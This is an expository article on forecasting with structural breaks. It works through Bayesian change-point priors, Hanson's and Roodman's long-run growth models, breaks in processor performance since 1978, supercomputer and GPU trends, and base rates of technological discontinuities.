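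Even a prior that looks neutral can favor late breaks. Suppose the first of two breaks is equally likely in any year, and the second is equally likely in any year after the first. The second break then has a 4.8% chance of falling in the last possible year, about five times its chance under an even spread, because a late first break leaves few years for the second.

Koop and Potter's remedy is to let breaks happen after the sample ends. A model that allows two breaks can place one or both of them in the future, so it estimates from the data how many have already happened. In *Estimation and Forecasting in Models with Multiple Breaks*, Koop and Potter (2007) built a full forecasting model on this idea. Regime lengths follow Poisson distributions, which peak around a typical length, and the typical lengths come from a common distribution, so past regimes help to predict how long the next will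 last. The parameters of a new regime are centred on those of the previous regime, whereas Pesaran and colleagues centred them on the average of all regimes.

The 2004 version of the paper applied the model to the volatility of quarterly US economic growth from 1947 to 2004. Many economists had described this series with a single break, a drop in volatility around 1984. Koop and Potter found about 40 regimes, separated by about 39 breaks. One break in 57 years implies a less than 2% chance of a break each year, while 39 imply a break about every year and a half. Both descriptions can fit the data, because one large drop can be modeled as a long run of small steps. A forecaster therefore can't take the frequency of breaks from one model and their size from another.

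### Do break models improve forecasts?

The best evidence on whether these models improve forecasts comes from *The Contribution of Structural Break Models to Forecasting Macroeconomic Series* (Bauwens, Koop and colleagues, 2011), which compares them across 60 series. The series cover 39 US economic variables from 1959 to 2011, with quarterly data for all 39 and monthly data for 21. About three-quarters of the series had at least one break, according to the 2013 revision.

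The number of breaks found in the Treasury bill rate depended strongly on the model. Versions of Pesaran and colleagues' model and of Koop and Potter's found zero to three breaks in the quarterly rate and two to six in the monthly rate. An estimate of the hazard of a break based on counting past breaks would therefore also depend on the model.

Bauwens and colleagues forecast roughly the last 60% of each series, adding one observation at a time and estimating every model again. They compared break models with simpler ones, such as a model fitted only to the last five years. They judged the central forecasts by root mean squared error:

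| Series and horizon | Share in which a break model had the smallest error |
|---|---|
| Quarterly, one quarter ahead | 85% |
| Quarterly, four quarters ahead | 77% |
| Monthly, one month ahead | 67% |
| Monthly, twelve months ahead | 67% |

These shares overstate how well the break models did. The quarterly comparison had ten break models and seven simpler ones, so break models would have won about 59% of the time if every model had the same chance. The best break model's error was also only 1.3% lower on average than the best simple model's for forecasts one quarter ahead and 1.9% lower for four quarters ahead, and neither difference was statistically significant.

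The result reversed when Bauwens and colleagues scored each forecast distribution by the probability it had placed near the actual outcome. The simpler models scored better in about 80% of the quarterly series, in 95% of the monthly series at one month ahead, and in all the monthly series at twelve months ahead. Again, the average differences weren't significant. Bauwens and colleagues attribute the reversal at least partly to differences in the width of the distributions, since the central forecasts were about equally accurate.

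The second test matters more for Monte Carlo forecasting, because a simulation draws from the whole input distribution. Bauwens and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that adding a standard break model will improve that distribution. However, the simpler models didn't assume stability. A model that uses only the last five years of data adapts to a break as older data drop out. It can do this with quarterly data and short horizons, but a ten-year forecast has to be made before the model can adapt to breaks within those ten years.

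Bauwens and colleagues used the same simple models and loose priors for every series, and they recommend tailoring break models to each case. The choice of prior can matter more than the choice of model. One alternative prior reduced the score of a Koop–Potter model's forecast distributions by an average of 13%. Bauwens and colleagues also simplified Koop and Potter's model by dropping its Poisson distribution for regime lengths, so their results don't show whether letting the chance of a break depend on a regime's age improves forecasts.

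Their models also required volatility and the other parameters to break at the same time. Maheu and Song (2013) allowed either or both to break, and reported more precise forecasts for Canadian inflation. Even a correct model of breaks might not explain every change in forecasting performance, because parameter breaks are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's accuracy to change over time (Rossi 2022, *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*).

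### Tracking the time since the last break

Pesaran and colleagues analysed fifty years of data at once. Adams and MacKay's online method instead updates the probability of each run length (the time since the last break) with every new observation. It multiplies each probability by how well that run predicted the observation, then splits each run in two, using the hazard $H$:

$$\text{run continues: } w_r \times \pi_r \times (1-H), \qquad \text{run ends: } w_r \times \pi_r \times H.$$

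Here $w_r$ is the previous probability of run length $r$, and $\pi_r$ is the probability density of the new observation under that run. The method adds the "run ends" terms to get the probability of run length zero, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one.

Suppose a quantity has averaged one doubling a year for so long that this pace is certain, and yearly readings scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.2 doublings. Each year there is a 10% chance (the hazard) that a new regime begins. The new regime's pace comes from a normal distribution centred on one doubling a year, wide enough that the regime's first reading has a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. The next two readings are both 0.5 doublings.

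| | Old regime continues | New regime from year 1 | New regime from year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first reading | 90.0% | 10.0% | |
| After the first reading | 62.0% | 38.0% | |
| Before the second reading | 55.8% | 34.2% | 10.0% |
| After the second reading | 8.4% | 83.2% | 8.4% |

The density of the first reading is 0.09 under the old regime and 0.48 under a new one, so the probability of a break rises from 10% to 38%. By the second year, a regime that began in year 1 already has one reading, and the expected value of the second is about 0.58 doublings. The second reading has a density of 1.41 under that regime, so the regime's probability rises sharply. The probability that a break has happened is then 92%. With a hazard of 2% instead of 10%, the same two readings would raise it to only 66%.

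With a constant hazard, the probability that a regime ended just after the latest reading equals the hazard, however strange that reading was, because only readings made within a new regime can provide evidence for it. The stated hazard therefore has the most influence on breaks too recent for the data to show.

Adams and MacKay also draw the parameters of every new regime from a fixed prior, so their algorithm doesn't learn from past breaks how large the next one is likely to be. Pesaran and colleagues' common distribution makes this possible, but it requires more computation and a prior on the spread.

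### Hazards and the age of a regime

A hazard function also determines how long regimes last. *Bayesian Online Prediction of Change Points* (2019) notes that a constant hazard gives lengths that follow a geometric distribution, so one period is the most probable length and each longer length is less probable than the one before. Koop and Potter considered that pattern too restrictive for many series and chose Poisson lengths partly for that reason. If the typical length is known, a Poisson distribution gives a hazard that rises with the regime's age.

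A forecaster's estimate of the hazard can fall as a regime ages, even when each regime's own hazard is constant. Suppose some regimes are fragile and others durable, and the forecaster can't tell which kind the present one is. Fragile regimes tend to end early, so one that has survived for many years is probably durable. The table compares three models, each of which gives a new regime either an average hazard of 10% or an average length of ten years.

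| Year of the regime | Constant hazard, known to be 10% | Constant hazard, unknown, averaging 10% | Poisson length, averaging ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 10% | 7.1% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 10% | 5.3% | 24% |
| 15 | 10% | 4.2% | 44% |

The middle column starts from a hypothetical record of one break and nine years without a break, and adds another year without a break each time the regime survives. By year 15, the hazard in the last column is about ten times that in the middle column. A single series seldom contains enough completed regimes to show which column is right. The Treasury bill sample has six completed regimes, lasting from about three to thirteen years.

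The choice also affects the forecast straight after a break. In Pesaran and colleagues' model, each regime has its own hazard, so a break replaces a regime that has lasted with one that may not. By a simple count, their estimates imply a monthly hazard of 0.6% for the regime that had lasted 100 months and 2.8% for a new one. If all regimes share one hazard, as in the example below, a break only adds one event to the count.

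### One break in seven years

Suppose a series has seven yearly observations and a break occurred in one of those years. Dividing one by seven gives an estimated hazard of 14% a year, which implies a 54% chance of another break within five years if the forecaster treats the hazard as known.

A Beta($a$, $b$) prior on the yearly hazard $h$ allows for uncertainty about the hazard. Its density is proportional to $h^{a-1}(1-h)^{b-1}$, and its mean is $a/(a+b)$. The likelihood of one break and six quiet years is proportional to $h(1-h)^6$. Multiplying the prior by this likelihood gives a Beta($a+1$, $b+6$) posterior.

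Beta(1,1) makes every hazard from 0 to 100% equally likely. After the seven years it becomes Beta(2,7), so the chance of a break next year is 2/9 and the chance of a quiet year is 7/9. If next year is quiet, the distribution becomes Beta(2,8) and the chance of another quiet year rises to 8/10. Over five years, the chance of no break is

$$\frac{7}{9}\times\frac{8}{10}\times\frac{9}{11}\times\frac{10}{12}\times\frac{11}{13} = \frac{7\times 8}{12\times 13} \approx 0.36,$$

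which leaves a 64% chance of at least one break.

Beta(1,19) starts from an average hazard of 5% and becomes Beta(2,25). The same steps give

$$\frac{25}{27}\times\frac{26}{28}\times\frac{27}{29}\times\frac{28}{30}\times\frac{29}{31} = \frac{25\times 26}{30\times 31} \approx 0.70,$$

or a 30% chance of a break.

| | Beta(1,1) | Beta(1,19) |
|---|---|---|
| Average hazard before the data | 50% | 5% |
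| Chance of a break within five years, before the data | 83% | 21% |
| Average hazard after the data | 22% | 7.4% |
| Chance of a break within five years, after the data | 64% | 30% |

The data are too weak to show which prior is better. One break in seven years has a probability of 12.5% under Beta(1,1) and 20.5% under Beta(1,19), so the evidence favours the second by only 1.6 to 1. A forecaster who initially gave the two priors equal weight would put the chance of a break at 43%. With ten times as much data at the same rate, or ten breaks in seventy years, the chance would be 55% under the first prior and 47% under the second.

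Beta(1,1) treats a yearly hazard above 50% as just as likely as one below. Anyone who fits a trend to several years of data already believes that such trends usually last longer than a hazard above 50% would imply. Beta(1,19) is more plausible for a trend of this kind, but the 19 needs support from outside the seven years. It could come from a hazard estimated on a longer record, such as decades of computer hardware data, if the forecaster has reason to think that the two series break about equally often.

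The example also treats the past break as certain. A forecaster might instead give it a 70% probability and give the other 30% to seven years without a break. The chance of a break in the next five years would then fall from 64% to 56% under Beta(1,1), and from 30% to 26% under Beta(1,19). Doubt about whether the break happened therefore matters less here than the choice of prior.

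## World output over the long run: predicting the next growth mode

Pesaran and colleagues estimated the next interest-rate regime from seven earlier ones. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson described the whole of economic history as a series of three growth modes, each with its own constant doubling time. He used the past changes of mode to forecast the date and speed of the next. His main candidate for its cause was computers that replace most human labour. The figures here come from his May 2000 revision.

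### Hunting, farming and industry

Hanson used estimates of world output by the economist Brad De Long, who derived most of them from population figures. Hanson replaced the figures before 10,000 BC with two population estimates, about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. This gave him 54 data points.

To join an old mode with output $x$ to a new mode with output $y$, he used the function

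$$C(x,y,a) = (x^a + y^a)^{1/a}.$$

Both $x$ and $y$ grow exponentially, and $a$ controls how abruptly the new mode takes over. If $a$ is 1, total output is the sum of the two. If $a$ is very large, total output equals the larger of the two, so the switch is instant. A small $a$ makes the switch gradual. Hanson joined the hunting and farming modes this way, then joined the result to industry.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings of output it added | $a$ |
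|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 times | 8.9 | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times | over 9.2 | 0.094 |

Hanson treated brain growth in the largest animals as the mode before hunting. Those brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, and the speed-up for hunting is relative to that rate.

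In 2000 the world economy was doubling about every 15 years rather than every 6.3. In Hanson's model this was because the change from farming to industry was only about half complete. His fitted values imply that output would grow 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019 as the change continued. By the figures in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), it only doubled. De Long's series also allows for better products, but adding that allowance at its earlier rate would raise the growth only to about 2.3-fold. Hanson still expected the doubling time to approach six years in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, but this has not shown up so far.

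### The date and speed of the next mode

Hanson assumed that each new mode's speed-up and length are fresh draws from distributions that stay the same throughout history, so past values are samples of what might come next. Dividing 6.3 years by the three speed-ups in the table gives a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks.

Hanson estimated the date of the next mode in two ways. If industry adds as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. The second method counts how many times a mode's own output doubles while that mode dominates. Farming's output doubled about 7.6 times, and 7.6 doublings of 6.3 years each, starting in 2020, lead to 2067. Using the count for hunting gives 2075, and using the count for animal brains gives 2120. Hanson concluded that, provided faster modes are possible, a new one was likely within a century,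 with a doubling time perhaps as short as two weeks. In the abstract of a later version, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a change.

He also refitted the model to data ending in 1900. The doubling time for industry hardly changed, at 6.4 years, but the date at which industry began to dominate moved from 2020 to 2060. The refitted model forecast 22-fold growth over the twentieth century, while actual growth was 37-fold. This tested the model on a growth mode already under way, which is easier to forecast than one that hasn't begun.

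A harder test is to apply Hanson's rule to the farming era. Dividing farming's doubling time of 909 years by each of the two earlier speed-ups predicts that the industrial economy would double every 3.7 or 6.0 years, close to Hanson's estimate of 6.3. The world economy has never sustained growth that fast, however. The rule does much worse on the date. If farming had lasted for as many doublings as hunting, industry would have begun to dominate around AD 3200.

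### Two transitions and an analogy

Only two of the three speed-ups are changes in economic growth. The third compares economic growth with growth in the size of animal brains. The forecast date is based on equally little evidence, since hunting and farming are the only completed economic modes, and the length of the hunting mode depends on where the data begin.

Hanson called the estimate of one to two weeks "remarkably precise". One can check this by treating the logarithms of the speed-ups as draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread, and calculating a 90% prediction interval for the next draw:

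| Speed-ups used | Number | 90% interval for the next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| The two economic transitions | 2 | under a day to 7 months |
| The same two, plus animal brains | 3 | 5 days to 5 weeks |
| Hanson's alternative model, including brains | 4 | under a day to 70 years |

The alternative model is a plain sum of four exponentials. It has the same number of free parameters and fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7%. But it needs an extra mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, so its last two speed-ups are only about 15-fold and 4-fold. Its forecast interval includes a slowdown. Hanson preferred three modes partly because he couldn't find a natural interpretation for the extra one. That preference is reasonable, but most of his forecast's precision comes from it. When he announced an earlier version of the forecast in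 June 1998, he gave a range of one month to four years.

The case for a common distribution is also weak. Hanson suggests that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, or that the chances of discovering one rise with the economy's size. Either would be a reason to measure the wait in doublings of output instead of years, but wouldn't explain why the next mode should be about 150 times faster than the last. *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, accepts Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess but finds no strong reason for growth modes to follow any pattern. The sample also contains no mode that ended in stagnation, because both completed economic modes gave way to faster growth.

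### The quality of the ancient figures

The doubling time for hunting depends almost entirely on Hanson's two prehistoric population figures, and both have problems. Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that the first figure, 10,000 people in 2 million BC, is an estimate of the breeding population from which modern humans descend, not of everyone alive. The second figure, half a million, comes from multiplying an inhabited area by a population density, but the published inputs multiply to 9.65 million. That is more than the 4 million usually assumed for 10,000 BC, and would leave no growth to fit over the intervening 740,000 years.

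Roodman kept the older figures that Hanson had rejected, which start with 125,000 people in 1 million BC. They give a similar doubling time of about 200,000 years, but the hunting mode then lasts about five doublings instead of nine. That would move Hanson's date from 2075 to about 2050.

Later figures are better but still poor. Estimates of world output before 1500 are mostly population estimates multiplied by a near-subsistence income of around $400 per person a year. Ben Garfinkel reviewed the evidence in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) and found most premodern data extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, one widely used population series for 10,000 BC to 400 BC comes from a single speculative paragraph.

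### Roodman's single process

Roodman's model has no separate modes. World output $Y$ follows one random process from 10,000 BC to 2019:

$$dY = (sY^{1+B} + \delta Y)\,dt + \sigma Y^{1+B/2}\,dW.$$

Here $s$ measures reinvestment, $\delta$ is depreciation (negative in the fit), $dW$ is a random shock and $\sigma$ sets the size of the shocks. Dividing the first part by $Y$ gives an expected growth rate of $sY^B + \delta$. If $B$ is zero, growth is exponential. If $B$ is positive, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. The economic reasoning is that everyone can use the same idea at once. Doubling the number of workers and machines doubles output, but doubling technology as well quadruples it. A larger economy can also pay for more research.

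Roodman estimated $B$ at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Ignoring shocks and depreciation, each doubling of output then takes $2^{-0.55}$, or about 68%, of the time the previous one took. Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, so output in the model becomes infinite, with a median date of 2047 and a 95% range of 16 years either way. For that to happen in 2047, the doublings after 2019 would have to take about 9, 6, 4 years and so on, while the last actual doubling took 19 years.

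Roodman reads the projection of infinite output as a sign that the economy is unstable and could either take off or collapse. He doesn't expect output to become infinite, because new ideas take time to spread and natural resources are limited. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and projected that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. But the population growth rate peaked in 1968 and had halved by 2020, which the curve didn't allow for.

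Errors in ancient data affect Roodman's date less than Hanson's. When Roodman scaled the oldest output figures up or down by a factor of 2.7, and later ones by less, his median moved only from 2047 to 2043 or 2050. Recent data affect his date more than ancient data do. With the series cut off in 2000, the median was 2031, so the next nineteen years of data made it sixteen years later.

The model treats the agricultural and industrial revolutions as large random fluctuations around a smooth acceleration. To test this at each date, Roodman fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated 10,000 futures and checked where actual output fell among them. Output was above the 90th percentile in 1820, 1870 and 1913, while the four readings since 1990 were at low percentiles. If the model were right, the percentiles would be independent, and the chance of three in a row above the 90th anywhere in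 his 14 tests would be about 1%. The nineteenth century therefore looks like a break, even under a model designed to do without breaks. In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Roodman accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes.

### Separate modes or one acceleration

The two models differ most in what they predict for the next few decades. Roodman's model implies that growth should have been about 7% a year by 2020 and rising, while Hanson's implies that it should rise only gradually until a new mode appears and then jump within a few years. Several more decades of growth at 3% or 4% would therefore be strong evidence against Roodman's model but little evidence about whether a new mode is coming.

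The forecasts are more alike further ahead. Roodman noted that Hanson's logic, applied repeatedly, also leads to a singularity. A mode that doubled output every two weeks and lasted eight doublings would end in four months, and the next would double output about every two hours.

Past data can't settle the choice between Hanson's model and Roodman's. Hanson fitted his curves without specifying a probability distribution for the errors, so we can't calculate how probable the data are under his model and compare that with Roodman's. Roodman's formal test rejected only constant exponential growth throughout history. Garfinkel considered a more serious rival, a one-off jump in growth around the industrial revolution, and judged it at least as consistent with the evidence as a long, smooth acceleration.

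The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed. A model with several exponentials has more parameters, so it should fit better even if it is wrong, but Christiano thought it fitted the data after 1500 very badly. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few centuries needn't look like a sum of exponentials, and that crops brought from the Americas had also boosted population growth in that period.

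Much of this dispute depends on whether growth was already speeding up before 1500, and Christiano's arithmetic shows how weak the evidence is. Suppose population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. The same rate over the previous 10,000 years would imply 13,000-fold growth, which is far too much, so growth must have accelerated. But if the estimate for AD 1 is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth, which is plausible without any acceleration. Roodman's data have an uncertainty of 75% for AD 1. Data on METR's time horizon are far better, but it is still hard to choose between a break and a smooth curve.

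In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson answers the complaint that his model can't be tested for a century. He argues that it also predicts that past growth accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 to 5,000 years ago, without the sudden revolution in human behaviour that many archaeologists once placed around 50,000 years ago. He cites finds of older stone-tipped spears and early settlements as support. But a gradual change fits Roodman's model just as well and conflicts with Hanson's own fit. With $a$ at 2.4, farming's share of the weight in the growth rate rises from 10% to 90% in only about 2,400 years.

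A forecaster can give some weight to faster growth without accepting either model. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* calls this an "ignorance perspective", on which growth has sped up greatly over history for reasons nobody fully understands and so might do so again. This supports a probability above zero for another speed-up this century, but the forecaster has to judge how large that probability is.

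## Processor performance since 1978: a break rate from four changes of pace

Engineers have timed computer processors on standard test programs for decades, whereas estimates of world output before 1500 are largely guesswork. *Computer Architecture* (Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis, 2025), a standard textbook, divides the processor record into five periods of steady growth. That gives four breaks, twice as many as Hanson had for the world economy, and each has a known engineering cause.

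### Five periods of growth

The textbook's opening chapter, *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2026), compares leading chips with the VAX-11/780, a late-1970s minicomputer, on the SPEC integer benchmarks. Each slope ratio in the table is the logarithm of one period's yearly growth factor divided by the logarithm of the previous period's.

| Period | Growth a year | Doubling time | Slope relative to the previous period |
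|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 25% | 3.1 years | |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years | 1.88 |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years | 0.49 |
| 2011–2015 | 12% | 6.1 years | 0.55 |
| Since 2015, previous edition | 3.5% | 20 years | 0.30 |
| Since 2015, latest edition | 9% | 8 years | 0.76 |

The 3.5% comes from the previous edition's caption, which appears in *Concepts Introduced in Chapter 1*, a set of Florida State University lecture slides. That caption also gives 22% for the first period, which would make the first slope ratio 2.1.

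### What ended each period

The speed-up of 1986 happened because manufacturers switched to microprocessors, which put a whole processor on one chip, and designers adopted RISC (reduced instruction set computer) designs, which use simpler instructions. Engineers at Digital Equipment Corporation later compared RISC with the older, more complex design. The older design ran about three-quarters as many instructions per program but needed five or six times as many clock cycles for each, so RISC chips were about four times faster.

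The slowdown of 2003 came mainly from heat. The power that a transistor uses in switching is proportional to

$$C V^2 f,$$

where $C$ is its capacitance, $V$ the voltage and $f$ the clock frequency. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its former size. Capacitance and voltage both fall to 0.7 of their old values, and the frequency can rise by a factor of $1/0.7$. Power per transistor falls to $0.7 \times 0.7^2 / 0.7 = 0.49$, and the transistor's area also falls to $0.7^2 = 0.49$. Twice as many transistors now fit in the same space and each runs about 40% faster, but the chip gets no hotter. This rule, that smaller transistors keep power density constant, is called Dennard scaling after Robert Dennard, who described it in 1974.

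It ended around 2004, because engineers couldn't lower the voltage any further without making the circuits unreliable. At a fixed voltage, the same shrink doubles the power per unit of area, or raises it by 43% if the frequency stays the same. Clock rates, which had been climbing by almost 40% a year, nearly stopped rising. As the National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains, higher frequencies needed more power, and chips already used so much that further increases were hard to justify economically.

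Designers were also running out of ways to overlap instructions from a single program. A modern processor core may have 60 instructions in progress at once, about 15 of them branches whose outcomes it must predict. To waste no more than 10% of the work, it must predict each branch correctly 99.3% of the time. In 2004 Intel cancelled its high-performance single-processor projects and turned to chips with several cores.

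By 2011 the extra cores were bringing smaller gains. If a share $s$ of a program has to run one step after another, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up from $n$ cores to

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/n}.$$

When $s$ is 10%, four cores make the program 3.1 times faster, eight make it 4.7 times faster, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster.

The change in 2015 reflects the weakening of Moore's law, which held that the number of transistors per chip doubles every two years. If the law had held after the textbook's 2010 edition, chips in 2022 would have had about 106 billion transistors, but Apple's M2 chip had 20 billion.

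These causes fit poorly with a model in which breaks arrive independently. The limit on heat pushed designers towards more cores, and Amdahl's law then limited what those cores could do, so the 2003 break helped cause the 2011 break. The heat limit also followed years of observable growth in chip power. A hazard that depended on chip power would therefore have risen before 2003, whereas a constant hazard would have stayed the same.

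### A hazard from four breaks

If breaks nevertheless come at a constant average rate $\lambda$, the number in $T$ years follows a Poisson distribution:

$$P(k) = \frac{(\lambda T)^k e^{-\lambda T}}{k!}.$$

The previous edition's record has four breaks in the forty years from 1978 to 2018, so the best estimate of $\lambda$ is 0.1 a year. The exact 95% interval is 0.027 to 0.26 a year, or 1.09 to 10.24 expected breaks in forty years. Four or more breaks would have had a 2.5% chance at the lower rate, as would four or fewer at the upper rate.

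The chance of at least one break in the next five years is $1 - e^{-5\lambda}$, which is 39% for the best estimate of $\lambda$, 13% for the lower end of the interval and 72% for the upper. Forty years of data therefore rule out treating a processor trend as permanent, but leave the five-year risk very uncertain.

A forecaster in 2003 would have had even less data. One break in 25 years gives a rate of 0.04 a year, which implies a 45% chance of a break by 2018. The only past break was a speed-up, so a model that estimated break sizes from the record would have raised the forecast. Growth at 52% a year would have made processors about 530 times faster by 2018, but by the previous edition's rates they became about nine times faster. Knowing about the heat limit would have helped the forecaster far more than counting breaks.

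### The size of the next break

Three of the four breaks were slowdowns, but this is weak evidence that slowdowns are more likely than speed-ups. If the two were equally likely, at least three of four breaks would be slowdowns 31% of the time.

The sizes of the four changes are no more informative. Treating the logarithms of the four ratios as draws from a normal distribution, as with Hanson's speed-ups, gives a median of 0.63 for the next ratio and a 90% prediction interval from 0.08 to 4.8. At the ends of that interval, a quantity that doubles every year would slow to one doubling in twelve years or speed up to almost five doublings a year. Using the latest edition's 9% instead of 3.5% only narrows the interval to between 0.16 and 3.9.

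Neighbouring ratios also share a growth rate, so the four ratios provide less evidence than four independent ones would. If the true rate for 2011 to 2015 were 15% instead of 12%, the third ratio would rise from 0.55 to 0.68 and the fourth would fall from 0.30 to 0.25.

### Dates chosen from a chart

The Poisson interval assumes that there were four breaks, but the estimated size of the last one has already shrunk. The previous edition had only about three years of data after 2015, and too few results on the 2017 version of the benchmarks to plot. With several more years of data, the estimate of growth since 2015 rose from 3.5% a year to 9%, not far below the 12% of the period before. Some of the revision may come from extra cores, since the newer chart covers chips with up to eight cores, while those in the older chart usually had four.

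Hennessy and colleagues support their dates with engineering explanations, not a statistical search like those economists ran on productivity. A standard test on the data to 2018 couldn't have found the 2015 break, because Hansen's rule excludes break dates in the first and last 15% of a sample, which here rules out any date after 2012. The chart may also omit a break, since it has a single rate of 25% a year until 1986, while the chapter's text describes growth of roughly 35% a year once microprocessors appeared in the late 1970s.

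The count also depends on which computers one includes. Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026), a blog post, fits trends to SPEC integer results for a wide range of computers, not only the leading ones. Growth was about 26% a year on the 1992 and 1995 versions of the benchmark, 14% on the next two and 10.5% on the 2017 version. The post attributes a single break, around 2007, to the end of Dennard scaling. But the largest drop in its growth rates comes between the 1995 and 2000 versions, which suggests an earlier date.

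| Record | Breaks | Breaks per year | Chance of a break within five years (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading chips, 1978–2018 | 4 | 0.10 | 39% (13% to 72%) |
| Leading chips, 1978–2022, without the 2015 break | 3 | 0.07 | 29% (7% to 63%) |
| Wide range of computers, 1992–2025 | 1 | 0.03 | 14% (under 1% to 57%) |

Break sizes are just as sensitive to the choice of metric. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) collects estimates of how fast processors' speed on a single sequence of instructions grew after 2004. Bill Dally of Nvidia had predicted 19% a year but thought the true figure was closer to 5%, and in a graph by Chuck Moore of AMD, speeds appeared to have recently started falling. Using 5% would make the slope ratio for the 2003 break 0.12 instead of 0.49. The textbook's 23% is higher at least partly because the fastest SPEC results since 2007 have used software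 that automatically spreads a program over several cores.

### Supercomputers and GPUs

TOP500 is a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers, ranked by their speed at solving large systems of equations. The slides for the June 2018 list mark two bends in its performance chart, at June 2008 and June 2013 (TOP500, 2018). According to The Next Platform, a trade publication, the slowest system on the list began to fall behind its trend in June 2008, and the combined speed of all 500 systems began to do so in June 2013. The Register (2014) put growth in supercomputing speeds at 90% a year from 1994 to 2008 and 55% a year more recently, a slope ratio of 0.68.

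Neither date matches a processor break, although the cause may be the same. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* attributes the 2008 bend to the end of Dennard scaling. Supercomputer builders could make up for slower chips by buying more of them, until they reached the limits of their power supply and budgets. Feldman (2017), in *TOP500 Meanderings*, also blames power limits and the slowing of Moore's law, though he found no definitive cause. He adds that the average system was staying on the list three times as long as in 2008. If one physical limit did slow processors in 2003, the slowest supercomputers in 2008 and the whole list in 2013, a forecaster who treats these as three independent breaks is counting one event three times.

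The combined speed of the systems on the TOP500 list has grown by 39% a year since June 2018, and the speed of the slowest system by 18%, by the figures in 翁 (2026), *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, a Chinese news report on the November 2026 list. In the latest half-year the combined speed rose by only 4.4%, or about 9% a year. Only 27 systems were new, the lowest turnover in the list's history according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

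That could be another break, but half a year is too short to tell. The total jumps when a single large machine arrives, and LineShine alone supplies 11% of the combined speed. Buyers are also putting much of the newest hardware into AI data centres instead of traditional supercomputers, so the list's growth can slow even as growth in the world's computing power speeds up. 翁 cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that the AI computing capacity added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year.

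The usual measure for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips behind most AI systems, is computing speed per dollar. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* fitted a single trend to 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. It found that this measure doubled every 2.46 years on average (about 33% growth a year), or every 2.07 years for GPUs used in machine learning (about 40%). Over the same period, annual performance growth in leading general-purpose chips slowed to 12% and then less. The GPU data start too late to show a break in 2003, and a single fitted line can't show whether the pace changed in 2008, 2011, 2013 or 2015.

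The newer figures in Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* cover the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. This is faster than the earlier 40% for machine-learning GPUs, but it gives little reason to infer a break, because the interval includes 40% and the newer series weights chips by spending and measures performance differently.

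Within those three years, however, growth was 6% a year until mid-2024 and then close to 100%. A forecaster who treated this as a break would record a slope ratio of about 12, larger than any in the processor series. Epoch AI attributes the jump to buyers moving their spending to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips, and says growth comes in spurts with each product generation. A regime's slope is not very informative until the regime has lasted several product generations, and the processor regime of 2011 to 2015 lasted only four years.

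### Jumps in level and changes in slope

A wider survey of technologies might offer a better base rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020) examined 38 trends, including bridge spans, explosives and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It looked for discontinuities, which are sudden advances far ahead of the existing trend, and measured each in years of progress at the old rate. If a quantity has been rising by 2 units a year and then gains 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

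AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years. Fourteen of these were larger than a hundred years and clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend, like the jump in explosive power per kilogram that came with nuclear weapons. The average trend had about 0.001 of these large, clear discontinuities a year, which implies a 0.5% chance of one within five years. Neither of the two AI trends in the survey, chess ratings and image recognition, had a discontinuity of at least ten years.

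This rate is about a hundredth of the processor hazard because it counts discontinuities, which are jumps in level, rather than breaks, which are changes in growth rate. Growth may continue at its old pace after a jump, and a break need not involve a jump. When processor growth rose from 25% to 52% a year in 1986, the first year at the new pace brought 1.9 years of progress at the old one. That put processors 0.9 years ahead of trend, far short of the survey's ten-year threshold. The other three processor breaks were slowdowns, which would not turn up in a search for unexpectedly fast progress. In a Monte Carlo model, a jump multiplies the quantity once, while a break changes its growth in every later year, so the two need separate hazards.

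In a quick count, the researchers also found that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in growth rate, and that in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. Aircraft speed records, for instance, rose by 16 miles an hour a year before the Fairey Delta 2 flight of 1956 and by 129 afterwards. If this pattern holds generally, a forecaster who sees a sudden jump should also raise the probability that the growth rate has changed.

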